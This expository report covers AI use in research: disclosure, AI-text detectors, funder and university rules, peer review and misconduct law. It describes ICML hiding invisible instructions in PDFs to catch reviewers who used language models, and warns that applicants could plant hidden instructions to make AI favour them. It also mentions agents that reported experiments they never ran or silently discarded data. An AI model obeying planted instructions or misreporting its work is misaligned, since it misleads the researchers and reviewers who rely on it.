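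Mohapatra and Pruthi were concerned that 98% of the EMNLP disclosures and 77% of the ICLR ones included no sentence accepting responsibility, although 71% of the researchers they surveyed expected one. The omission is less serious because authors already accept responsibility when they submit a paper, and some people whom Weaver and McNeice's team consulted considered such a sentence redundant. It is also easy to copy. The same three-paragraph statement, in which the authors "take full responsibility", appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, and a detector rated it as AI-generated.

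Disclosures would be more useful if they detailed how authors used and checked the AI. Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, used software to search 10,000 biology preprints and found 2,575 that named an AI tool without stating a clear purpose and 216 that stated one. These counts are rough because nobody checked the software's classifications against human readings, and they conflict with a much higher overall disclosure rate given elsewhere in the paper. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *AI Best Practices*, asks authors for the name, version and developer of each tool, the dates of use and a description of what it did.

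Even that would not show whether anyone had checked the output. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues that authors who use AI for more than minor language correction should also keep a structured record of how they evaluated its output. One sample statement in Weaver and McNeice's draft describes an author who reran every analysis with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. If the chemist could honestly write that, a reviewer would know that the analyses had been checked, but not whether the chemist understood them. The objection is that keeping such a record takes time, and some of those consulted called it excessive.

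### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who trains researchers in using AI, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that researchers fail to disclose AI use mainly out of fear. A paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and any one of them who dislikes AI might recommend rejection. Researchers also told Staiman that they didn't know what to report, that reporting was too much work, or that publishers wouldn't check. Some did not realise that their word processor was using AI. Others saw AI use as a kind of plagiarism and tried to hide it, and Staiman's language-services company gets a growing number of requests to "de-AI" texts. His account draws on conversations, not a survey, but he has trained more than 30,000 researchers.

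Authors have some excuse for finding the rules confusing. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) points out that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar. Sage requires disclosure of ChatGPT but not of Grammarly, according to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, though either could produce the same corrected sentence. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). Some journals are becoming more specific. In August the JAMA Network published a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

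He and Bu described authors' reluctance as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That is fair to an author who has AI write the discussion section and answers "no" on the form, but too harsh on someone who had a chatbot fix the articles and prepositions and thought this counted as a grammar check.

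Experiments suggest that authors are right to worry about disclosing AI use, at least when they disclose nothing more. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann concluded in *The transparency dilemma* (2025) that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Jessica Reif and colleagues (2025) found that people judge others less favourably for using AI. Neither study specifically examined how reviewers judge papers. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that if authors disclose only that they used AI, readers may think less of both the researcher and the work before they can see how anyone checked it.

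An experiment by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Mohapatra and Pruthi, gave more encouraging results. Participants read research abstracts that disclosed different amounts of human and AI work. They gave the highest marks for clarity to text that a person had written and AI had edited, and the lowest marks for quality and trust to text written entirely by AI. When an abstract carried no disclosure, participants speculated about where it came from, and a disclosure settled those suspicions and increased trust. Authors who used AI only for editing may therefore gain by disclosing it, but those whose abstracts came entirely from a model have more to lose, even though this is a case where readers would most want to know.

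Part of the difficulty is that a missing disclosure could mean any of four things, according to Weaver and McNeice's draft: the authors used no AI, used it only in minor ways, hid a substantive use, or never thought about it. They are consulting on whether journals should require a statement from all authors, even if it only declares that there is nothing to disclose, as many already do for conflicts of interest. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now requires an explicit statement in every published manuscript and promises no "penalty" for using AI, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI and JCI Insight* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In the draft, critics of a universal requirement worry about the burden and about singling out AI. Still, the requirement would make authors who disclose AI use less conspicuous, and an author who had signed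 a false declaration could not easily claim to have misunderstood.

### What AI-text detectors can show

A journal that doubts its authors' answers about AI use can run their papers through a detector, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text. Some detectors rely on statistical patterns in the wording, and others are neural networks. Both kinds sometimes miss AI text and flag human text. A stricter threshold for flagging text usually means fewer false alarms but more missed AI text.

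Wolfrath and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on their 7,251 *JAMA Network Open* articles. It flagged an article if it calculated a probability above one half that more than 10% of the text was AI-generated. It flagged 195 articles (2.7%), and the monthly share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Only 3.1% of the flagged articles included a disclosure that AI was used in the writing. That figure probably understates compliance, because the 195 include articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of those presumably had no AI use to disclose.

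Those early articles give a rough idea of the detector's error rate. It flagged between 0% and 2.2% of them each month, and Wolfrath and colleagues regard most of those flags as false positives. It flagged only 6 of the 15 articles (40%) that disclosed AI use, though the other 9 may have contained too little AI text to be flagged.

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 papers with a detector that catches 40% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 20% of the papers, the detector catches 800 of the 2,000 AI papers and wrongly flags 160 of the 8,000 human ones, so about 17% of its flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 2% of the papers, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 196, so 71% of its flags are wrong. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second has far more human papers for each AI paper.

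In general, if *p* is the share of papers that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human papers that it wrongly flags, then the false share of accusations is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. Lowering *f* helps a great deal:

| Human papers wrongly flagged | False accusations if AI wrote 2% of papers | False accusations if AI wrote 20% of papers |
|---|---|---|
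| 2% | 71% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 5% |

A single error rate can also hide unfairness between groups. Cokyasar cites research by Liang and colleagues showing that detectors often misjudge authors who write in an additional language. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 10% of human papers by such authors, and AI wrote 20% of their papers, half of the accusations against them would be false. These authors also have some of the best reasons to use AI for language help, which most journals allow. Staiman advises publishers not to buy detectors, because the tools are unreliable and give authors the impression that AI help with writing is forbidden.

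A flag from an AI-text detector cannot prove misconduct by itself, but it can be a reasonable prompt for an editor to question the author, and a larger share of flags will be correct as AI writing becomes more common. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who disclosed AI use at submission has a ready answer. But even a perfect detector would examine only the prose. It would find nothing if a chemist let an AI agent run the whole analysis and then wrote the paper by hand, while a colleague who did every calculation personally and had a chatbot translate the draft could be flagged and questioned.

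## What funders, universities and peer review require

A journal usually sees research after it is finished. A funder sees the plan first and then pays for the work, so it can ask about AI use at several points and stop funding if something is wrong. But most funders' AI rules concern the application, and few cover the research that follows.

### From application to final report

For deadlines from 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. In the policy notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had let some lead researchers submit more than 40 applications each in a single round. The cap affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

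The rest of the notice affects every applicant. NIH will not consider an application if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it, because NIH does not regard such work as the applicant's original ideas. AI may help with "limited aspects", but NIH defined neither phrase in the notice. If the chemist thought of an experiment and had a model write the background section from notes, the application might still break the rule even though the idea was original. NIH plans to keep using technology that detects AI-generated content, but this technology would be unlikely to catch a colleague who took the whole idea from a model and typed the proposal by hand.

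In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, distinguishes substantive uses of AI, such as developing hypotheses, analysing data or generating an abstract, from minimal ones, such as translation or cutting the word count. UKRI expects applicants to be open about substantive use. They may not have AI generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement", which is a much weaker ban than NIH's. Wellcome, a large research charity, uses the same examples in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, but requires applicants to declare substantive use.

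Neither funder lets a declaration affect the assessment, and UKRI also tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This should reduce the fear that keeps many authors from disclosing AI use to journals. It also means that an assessor who suspects that a model produced the hypotheses has to judge them as if the chemist had produced them. The measures UKRI is introducing from October 2026 include interviews for higher-risk awards, and it forbids applicants to use AI during interviews. An interviewer can ask the chemist why the experiment needs that particular control, which tests authorial warrant far better than a tick-box does. Interviews take time, though, so UKRI will probably not hold them for most grants.

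The US National Science Foundation (NSF) only encourages applicants to describe how they used AI, though it holds them responsible for the accuracy of the result (*Notice to Research Community*, 2023). However, *Use of Generative AI in Research Proposals* (Chorover, 2026), an email sent to University of Arizona staff in April 2026, referred to NSF's "requirement" to disclose. NSF had promised to bring its proposal guide into line with the notice, but it later deferred publication of the guide and now changes its rules through separate notices. It took comments on proposed updates until 24 August 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and procedures*.

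China's rules are more specific about checking. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds much of the country's basic research. Its guide for 2026 applicants, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*, requires those who use AI to follow new research or collect references to have a person verify that the information and references are real and accurate. Applicants must also fully declare their use of AI and may not submit an application generated directly by AI. NSFC's list of misconduct cases, *国家自然科学基金委有关科研失信案件通报（2026年第1批）* (2026), includes a case of human ghostwriting. NSFC cancelled a researcher's grant, recovered the money and imposed a five-year ban because the researcher had bought the application from a company. An application written by a model raises much the same objection, although there may be no seller to trace.

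The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), updated in May, are not binding. They go further than most funders' rules in one respect, by recommending that applicants explain AI's role in the research they propose and carry out, as well as in writing the application. A funder that adopted this would learn at the outset that the chemist planned to leave the analysis to an agent, and could ask who would check it.

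| Body | Application written by AI | Declaring AI use | Possible consequences for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Not considered if AI substantially developed any section | Advised | Disallowed costs, suspension or termination of the grant, no future awards |
| NSF | No specific ban in the 2023 notice | Encouraged | Those under its misconduct rules |
| UKRI | Banned without human involvement | Expected if substantive | Rejection, bans (even indefinite), end of funding, return of unspent money |
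| Wellcome | Banned without human involvement | Required if substantive | Investigation |
| NSFC | Banned if AI generated it directly | Required | End of the review; in serious cases, loss of the grant and a ban |
| European Commission guidelines | No specific ban | Recommended if substantial | None |

UKRI's penalties apply only after an allegation of misconduct has been upheld. NIH can act sooner. If it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity and take enforcement action at the same time.

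Once the grant has started, the chemist faces fewer questions about AI. In a 2026 reminder, NIH and the Office of Research Integrity advised researchers to describe their AI tools in manuscripts and presentations, including any use in data analysis, in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They also listed uses that could amount to misconduct, such as generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way. NASA's science directorate requires researchers to cite any AI tool they use for proposals or award reports, including its version, the date and what it did, according to Marshall University's *NASA Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in Proposals and Reports*.

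### What universities take on themselves

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) passes NIH's rule on to its researchers. Its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the lead researcher to certify, before the university submits an application, that it is "not substantially developed by AI". The researcher would have to decide what "substantially" means before signing. If NIH later interpreted the word more strictly, the university could cite the signed certification.

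Other US universities also leave most of the work of compliance to individual researchers. In *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research* (2025), Ganguly, Johri and colleagues analysed guidance that 30 research-intensive universities had published by August 2024. Twenty-eight let researchers decide whether to use AI, but warned them about its risks. The universities expected researchers to learn how the models work, keep up with the rules of funders and publishers, and disclose their use properly. Ganguly and colleagues concluded that this guidance makes individual researchers responsible for compliance and accountable for any lapse. The team found suitable public guidance at only these 30 of the 146 universities in their category, so researchers at many of the others may have had even less help.

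It is reasonable to put some of this burden on the chemist, who knows what the agent did and is best placed to check it. But the university usually chooses which tools to pay for and what training to offer, and it may reward people for bringing in more grants. If it provides no secure tool and no training, blaming the chemist for using a public chatbot badly is only partly fair.

Many UK universities had not published separate guidance on AI in research by September 2025. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026), produced on behalf of the UK Committee on Research Integrity, examined what 44 universities and 23 national research bodies had made public by then. Eighteen of the national bodies had published something on AI in research. Of the universities, 27 had guidance focused on teaching and student assessment, and only 12 had separate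 guidance for research. Six offered researchers detailed help with building their skills, and one had a full set of strategy, policy and guidance. Some universities may keep their guidance on staff-only pages, which the review could not count.

The guidance that Uttley reviewed also gives universities duties, but vaguer ones. Researchers are accountable for AI-assisted results, while university leaders are responsible for "strategic direction" and for consistent policy across departments. A vice-chancellor's failure to set a direction is much harder to identify than a researcher's invented reference.

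Some universities do more in practice. Uttley found that some supply AI tools under contracts that keep their data out of model training, and others have built their own secure platforms or list approved tools for each level of data sensitivity. Some offer workshops. Many forbid AI detectors because they consider them unreliable, although NIH plans to keep using detection technology. The guidance also recommends audit trails, which record what the AI produced and how someone checked it, but researchers have to keep these themselves.

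Funders could require more of universities. Wellcome already obliges the organisations it funds to give staff guidance on AI. The European Commission recommends that organisations train staff at every career stage, monitor how they use AI and, where possible, run their own tools. NSFC requires host institutions to check that applications are truthful and complete, and can penalise those that don't. It also tells institutions not to use quotas or rewards to drive up the number of applications, whereas NIH's cap on applications applies only to individuals.

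China's Ministry of Science and Technology has gone furthest on record keeping. Under its guideline on responsible research, *负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）* (2023), researchers should deposit their original records and data with their institution within a month of publishing. The institution should check its researchers' important papers every three to five years, and look more closely at anyone who publishes many results in a short time. The ministry issued the guideline only for reference (*关于发布《负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）》的通知*, 2023), and the rule on deposits does not mention AI logs. Extending the rule to AI logs would be a modest step, and would let the university find out which measurements the agent discarded even if the chemist left or lost the files.

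### Why funders keep AI out of peer review

Funders and journals rely on other scientists to judge proposals and papers, and many of these reviewers now use AI too. Funders and journals that forbid this usually do so to protect confidentiality. A proposal contains unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot gives those ideas to a company that may store them or train on them. NSF treats anything uploaded to a tool outside its firewall as entering the public domain, and regards the upload as a breach of the pledge its reviewers sign. Cancer Research UK is adding AI to its confidentiality agreement, according to its *Policy on the use of generative artificial intelligence tools*.

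Funders differ over what else reviewers may do. NIH prohibits them from using generative AI for their critiques. UKRI lets them use it to polish the language of a review if they keep the proposal out of the tool, and Wellcome also lets them use it to check whether someone has already done the research. China's science ministry says reviewers should get consent from the review's organiser before using it.

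Confidentiality is a weaker reason to bar reviewers from using AI when the tool is secure. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, allows seven UK research bodies, including UKRI and Wellcome, to use protected AI tools to process applications. If a funder can safely put a proposal into such a tool to check eligibility, a reviewer could in principle safely use one to understand the proposal. The better objection to AI reviewing is that the funder chose the reviewer for their expertise and would get a model's opinion instead.

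The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer to one of two policies in its 2026 rules. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use a privacy-protecting model to explain difficult parts of a paper and polish the final review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. The European Commission, by contrast, advises reviewers against using AI even to understand a paper's main elements.

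### How ICML caught reviewers who used AI

Reviewers often use AI regardless. More than half of researchers in a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers said they had used AI in peer review, and a separate analysis estimated that 21% of reviews at another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, were AI-generated, according to AI Productivity. The survey figure presumably includes people who used AI only to correct a report's grammar, so it gives little indication of how many relied on it to judge a paper.

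*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML detected reviews written with language models. For each submitted paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly pasted in a model's output, because the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review at 0.0001, far lower than an ordinary AI-text detector can achieve.

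Conference organizers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them in 795 reviews. The organizers deleted those reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person designated to review for the conference in return for each paper's submission was among the 506.

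The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the true number of violations was probably higher. Most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, the trick was public knowledge for most of the review period, and a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the output. Agarwal and colleagues also took action only under Policy A. A Policy B reviewer who had a model write the entire review broke the rules too, and arguably did something worse than a Policy A reviewer who used one for polishing, but went unpunished in this exercise. The hidden phrases could reveal that a model had written part of a review, but not whether the judgement in it was the reviewer's own.

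The rejections also punished people who had done nothing wrong. A doctoral student could have a paper rejected because a senior co-author had pasted a review from a chatbot. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who neglected their duties could have all their own submissions rejected, regardless of merit. The threat gives co-authors a reason to monitor each other, though they can hardly supervise a confidential review.

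Applicants can also use hidden instructions to tell an AI system to favour their proposal, and the European Commission now advises funders to guard against this.

### Who answers for a review that a model wrote

Reviewers are formally accountable for AI-generated content in their reviews. ICML holds them "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews" whatever tools they used, and may discipline them for hallucinated content. ICLR also makes reviewers responsible for a model's output and requires them to disclose its use. The Australian Research Council may remove an assessment if it suspects improper use of AI, and may penalise the assessor if an investigation confirms it, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*.

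Researchers whose papers are rejected usually don't know who the reviewers were, and can only ask for reasons through an editor or a conference chair. *AI's latest casualty*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models let reviewers outsource their judgement without accountability, and that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to its source. Anonymous reviewers could be careless before AI, but an editor who asked one why they had called the sample too small could expect to hear something the reviewer had actually thought. A reviewer who pasted in a model's criticism can be penalised for it, but may be unable to explain it without working out a reason afterwards or asking the model for one.

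That leaves the editor or funder who acted on the review. The European Commission holds funders fully responsible for their own use of AI and advises them not to use it in judging the science. UKRI is exploring whether AI could help assess applications, starting with a trial that compares AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions people made. It promises to keep human judgement central. If UKRI later let a model's score decide which proposals went forward, rejected applicants would have no reviewer to question, and UKRI would have to explain the decisions itself.

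## When AI fabrication counts as research misconduct

Research misconduct is a more serious charge than breaking a journal's or funder's AI rule, and it has its own legal test, so an author can break such a rule without committing misconduct. In US health research, the test is in 42 CFR Part 93, a federal regulation that covers work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. The regulation does not apply to research that a company funds itself, such as OpenAI's mathematical preprints. The researcher's university normally investigates an allegation, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a federal office, then reviews the university's findings.

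The current version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), comes from the Department of Health and Human Services and has applied in full since 1 January 2026. To find misconduct, the university or the department must establish four things:

1. The researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarised something in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research.
2. This was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
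3. The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
4. The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not, a standard that lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.

Honest errors and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. The regulation has no separate test for AI, and ORI applied the existing test in its August 2026 guidance on generative AI.

### Fabrication and accepted practice

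Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. The chemist whose agent threw out a third of the measurements could therefore face a charge of falsification even if every number in the paper is real. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises the August guidance for the university's staff, ORI considers that failing to disclose the use of AI to generate or process data, or describing that use inaccurately, may be evidence of either offence.

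Hallucinated references are harder to classify. A reference in a paper's introduction is usually neither data nor a result, so ORI accepts that an invented one may fall outside the definition of fabrication. In a literature review, the references are themselves the data, so inventing them can be fabrication. Three months earlier, NIH and ORI staff had written in a reminder that presenting non-existent references as real "could constitute data fabrication", without limiting this to reviews. ORI's August position follows the wording of the regulation more closely. Oddly, it also means that an author who invents a whole study to support a claim may avoid the federal charge that inventing a measurement would bring.

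The second element, a departure from accepted practice, is difficult to apply while practice is still changing. The 2024 revision defines accepted practices by the codes and norms of researchers and institutions that receive Public Health Service money, and the policies of funders such as NIH can inform them. A committee that relies on journals' written policies can probably treat undisclosed AI use as a departure. This is harder to justify by what researchers do, because the very low disclosure rates in published papers suggest that they don't normally disclose AI use.

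Disclosing the use of AI helps an author but doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct. A chemist who discloses that an AI model filled in missing measurements can point to that disclosure if accused of deception. But if chemists don't accept filling gaps that way, the disclosed use may still be evidence of misconduct. Conversely, *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consultancy Ankura, points out that nobody should presume a breach of a university's AI policy is research misconduct.

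### Recklessness, honest error and proof

Someone acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly if they are aware of it. Most disputes about AI fabrication will concern recklessness, since few authors ask a model to invent things. To find recklessness, ORI's *Guidance on State of Mind* (May 2026) requires evidence that the person proposed, performed, reviewed or reported research, knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and was indifferent to it. Showing that they should have taken more care is not enough unless they knew there was a risk "under the particular circumstances".

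This differs slightly from an earlier definition, which Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (2025), traces to a 2018 case, *Office of Research Integrity v. Kreipke*. Kreipke knew that the laboratory he had joined was disorganised and kept poor records, but assumed that the material he put into his grants, articles and posters was reliable. The administrative law judge found this reckless, defining recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk for harm". The 2024 revision replaced the lack of proper caution with indifference. Spector-Bagdady leaves open whether the change will matter in practice.

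The newer wording could matter a good deal for AI. An author might know that chatbots invent references, check five of the sixty in a paper, find them sound and submit. Checking five is arguably not proper caution, but an author who checked any of them is hard to call indifferent. The newer wording would therefore favour that author, though a committee might decide that such a small check was only for show.

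The university or HHS has to prove misconduct, while the researcher has to prove any affirmative defence, a separate reason why the charge should fail. If a generative AI tool altered research data, ORI expects the researcher to prove that it was an honest error. A phone camera, for example, could automatically sharpen a photograph of a result without the user noticing. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after comments from universities and researchers, so it is uncertain whether a very careless mistake qualifies. This may matter less than it seems, because failing to prove honest error does not establish recklessness, and the committee must also weigh any credible evidence of honest error when it decides whether the university has proved its case.

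Establishing what someone knew depends largely on which records survive. ORI suggests looking at emails, computer files, successive drafts and interviews. With AI, the most useful record may be a conversation on a private chatbot account, which Ankura warns may be hard to find and recover after an allegation. A saved log could show whether the chemist asked the agent why it had dropped so many measurements.

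ORI will not accept an AI detector's output as the sole basis for a finding. Even a correct flag shows only that AI wrote some of the text, which is not misconduct under Part 93. A committee has to find out whether the research happened as reported. Experiments normally leave purchasing records, intermediate files and laboratory access logs that help show this.

### Four cases under the US test

Suppose an author cites an invented study in a paper's introduction to support a general remark that the disease is common. This is probably not misconduct in the US, since the reference is not data, though the author may still have broken the journal's rules. It could be misconduct if the author used a number from the invented study, such as an infection rate in an epidemic model. The made-up number would then be part of the data, and the committee would have to consider the author's state of mind.

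The case for misconduct is much stronger against an author who includes invented studies in a systematic review, which combines the results of all the relevant research on a question. Suppose the review averages eight real trials, in which a drug lowered a symptom score by 2 points on average, with two invented ones reporting a reduction of 12. If all ten count equally, the average doubles to 4. The references and their results are the data here, so the first element is easy to establish. Not opening the included studies would also be a significant departure from how researchers do such reviews. If the author knew that the tool invented studies and used its list unchecked, that looks reckless. It would look less reckless if two people had checked every entry against a database that wrongly listed the two invented trials.

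Misconduct is clearest when an author generates measurements with AI and reports them as coming from an experiment. The author knows that no experiment took place, so there is no need to argue about recklessness. Labelling the data as synthetic would remove the false claim, although using them might still depart from accepted practice. A chemist might instead pass on fabricated results believing them to be real, since agents often described work they had never done in the tests by Lee and colleagues. NSF's misconduct policy, which NIH quotes, covers fabrication through AI tools as well as by a person directly. Under Part 93, however, whether the chemist committed misconduct would depend on the chemist's own state of mind.

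An author may say they didn't know that the tool invents things. If that is true, they were not reckless, even if they could easily have found out. But a committee doesn't have to believe it. Chatbots commonly display warnings about mistakes, and the author may have attended a training course, corrected an invented reference before, or signed a form promising to check AI output. Any of these would be evidence that they knew. By now it is hard to believe that a regular user has never heard of hallucinated references. Ignorance is more plausible for less familiar failures, such as an agent that reports a run it never made or an analysis tool that fills in missing values without telling the user. A committee would have to decide whether knowing that AI makes mistakes in general counts as knowing about that particular risk. ORI's phrase about the particular circumstances suggests that it might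 not.

### European boards and the threshold of gross negligence

The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the academies' federation ALLEA revised in 2023, also treats fabrication, falsification and plagiarism as the core of misconduct. It lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications among other unacceptable practices, and leaves countries and institutions to handle allegations. Denmark, Norway and Sweden each have a national body for this, and in all three, gross negligence (a serious failure of care) is enough for misconduct. This standard generally allows a board to consider what a researcher ought to have known, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than in the US.

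Denmark's misconduct board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, decided two cases about AI-generated references in 2025 (*Årsberetning 2025*, 2026). In both, it held that using invented references without disclosing that they are invented is fabrication, because Danish law defines "data" broadly. It also called hallucination a known problem. Norway's national commission, Granskingsutvalget, considered a similar case in March 2026 (*Om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser*).

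| Case | Invented references | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish grant application | 8 | Not misconduct | An outside consultancy was responsible for the section, and the accused had reviewed the application as their own guidelines required |
| Danish journal manuscript | 10 | Misconduct | At least gross negligence, in an introduction that could influence the research design |
| Two Norwegian articles | 6 | Breach of research ethics, but not misconduct | The references had little effect on what the articles claimed |

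The manuscript was by Hans Bonde, a sports historian who was then a professor at the University of Copenhagen. One of its invented sources was by a "John Doe". Bonde admits a mistake but denies misconduct. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that he told a newspaper this was his first experience of AI in research and that the errors could do no harm because anyone could see they were fiction. The journal's editor did notice them, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript before publication. Such obvious errors do less harm, but they also suggest that he hadn't read his own introduction carefully.

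Bonde's lawyer has asked the board to reopen the case (University Post, *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling*, 2026). The request relies on a legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at Copenhagen, who argues that "data" means the material under study and not background literature. Thomas Riis, another Copenhagen law professor, disagrees because he thinks the documents behind the Danish law call for a broad reading (University Post, *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*). The lawyer also argues that the board ignored documented personal difficulties and was more lenient with a doctoral thesis containing 38 instances of plagiarism, mostly in a background chapter. The comparison is awkward for the board, which excused the thesis partly because of where the plagiarism appeared. Under the US test, Bonde would probably have been cleared at the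 first step because his references were not data.

In the Norwegian case, a university committee found misconduct, partly because the false references carried the names of real researchers. The national commission overturned the finding against the doctoral candidate. The authors had supplied real sources for four of the six references, and correcting the references had changed only one word of the text. The commission said this would clearly have been fabrication if the claims had no basis in real literature or distorted it. The candidate denied using AI, and the commission could not establish how the errors arose. It still called the failure to notice them negligent, and did not lower its standard because the candidate was still training.

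Asking whether a real source supports the claim seems a better way to treat invented references than asking whether references are data. A reader misled by an invented source is worse off when no real source supports the claim, whatever section the claim appears in. The drawback is that authors can look for real sources afterwards, so a committee has to judge whether the authors had relied on them.

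Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (September 2026) reported that Sweden's national board had dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, alleging that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Garbling a real reference while editing is not fabrication, so on her account there was no need to ask about gross negligence.

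A researcher may avoid a misconduct finding because nothing was invented, because they were not careless enough, or because the document was not research, and a dismissal by the Swedish board, Npof, doesn't by itself show which reason applied. In 2024 the board made 42 decisions. It found misconduct in 11, rejected 15 because the suspicions fell outside the law's scope, and cleared all the researchers in 16. In 5 of those 16, it found serious fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but neither intent nor gross negligence. Universitetsläraren reports in *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* that the board also rejected a complaint about a Swedish professor's partly AI-generated expert opinion because it fell outside the law's scope.

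### Whether negligence should count

The main argument for punishing ordinary negligence is that false results do the same damage regardless of the author's intent. Spector-Bagdady's example is the Baltimore case, which began with a 1986 immunology paper in *Cell* by Thereza Imanishi-Kari, David Baltimore and colleagues. A junior biologist spent a year trying to replicate the work, and investigators found Imanishi-Kari's records scattered around the laboratory. The researchers were eventually cleared for lack of intent, although they had gained from the publication while others dealt with the consequences of the errors. AI makes such cases more likely, because a careless author can now produce convincing errors quickly.

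The US rule on known risk also gives researchers a reason not to learn about AI errors. A researcher who takes a course on hallucinations and then skips a check is easier to find guilty of misconduct than a colleague who avoided the course and skipped the same check. A negligence standard would treat the two researchers alike.

A finding of misconduct can end a career, which seems excessive for one bad reference. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the affected papers tracked by Topaz, a researcher who studies invented citations, contained only one or two, which suggests that most were unintentional. These low counts are good evidence against deliberate fraud but weaker evidence against recklessness, since an author who never checks anything may also end up with only one or two. They also suggest that a negligence rule would produce a great many cases. In the US, the inquiry that precedes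 any full investigation may itself take 90 days.

A negligence rule would also need a standard of care, and most journals haven't said how much checking is enough. The rule might discourage corrections too, because if the chemist discovered after publication that the agent had discarded good data, reporting it would mean confessing to misconduct. A journal can correct or retract the paper without any finding about the chemist's state of mind, so correcting the scientific record doesn't require punishing carelessness.

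Spector-Bagdady proposes setting community standards for generative AI in advance and holding researchers to them, without having to prove fabrication. Research on human participants already works this way. A doctor treating a patient is generally liable only if a failure of care causes harm, but a doctor who enrols someone in a study without the required consent has broken the rules even if the participant is unharmed. For AI, a standard might require authors to open every reference and keep the logs of any automated analysis. An investigator could check this fairly easily, whereas fabricated data are getting harder to recognise. In one test that Spector-Bagdady cites, researchers had GPT-4 invent a dataset comparing surgical treatments, and the data seemed authentic to experts.

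Under such standards, a researcher with correct results could be punished for a missing log, though a modest penalty, such as having to repeat the analysis before publication, would make this tolerable. Rules written for today's tools may also soon be out of date, and poor compliance with disclosure rules suggests that researchers may not follow new standards either. The standards would still help under the existing US test. A researcher who has signed a written warning that an agent may report experiments it never ran can't later claim not to have known the risk. This would address much of the problem of researchers pleading ignorance without turning every careless mistake into misconduct.

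## Retractions, bans and other penalties for unchecked AI output

A journal can retract a paper, and a preprint server can ban its authors, even where a misconduct charge would fail.

### From a complaint to a retraction

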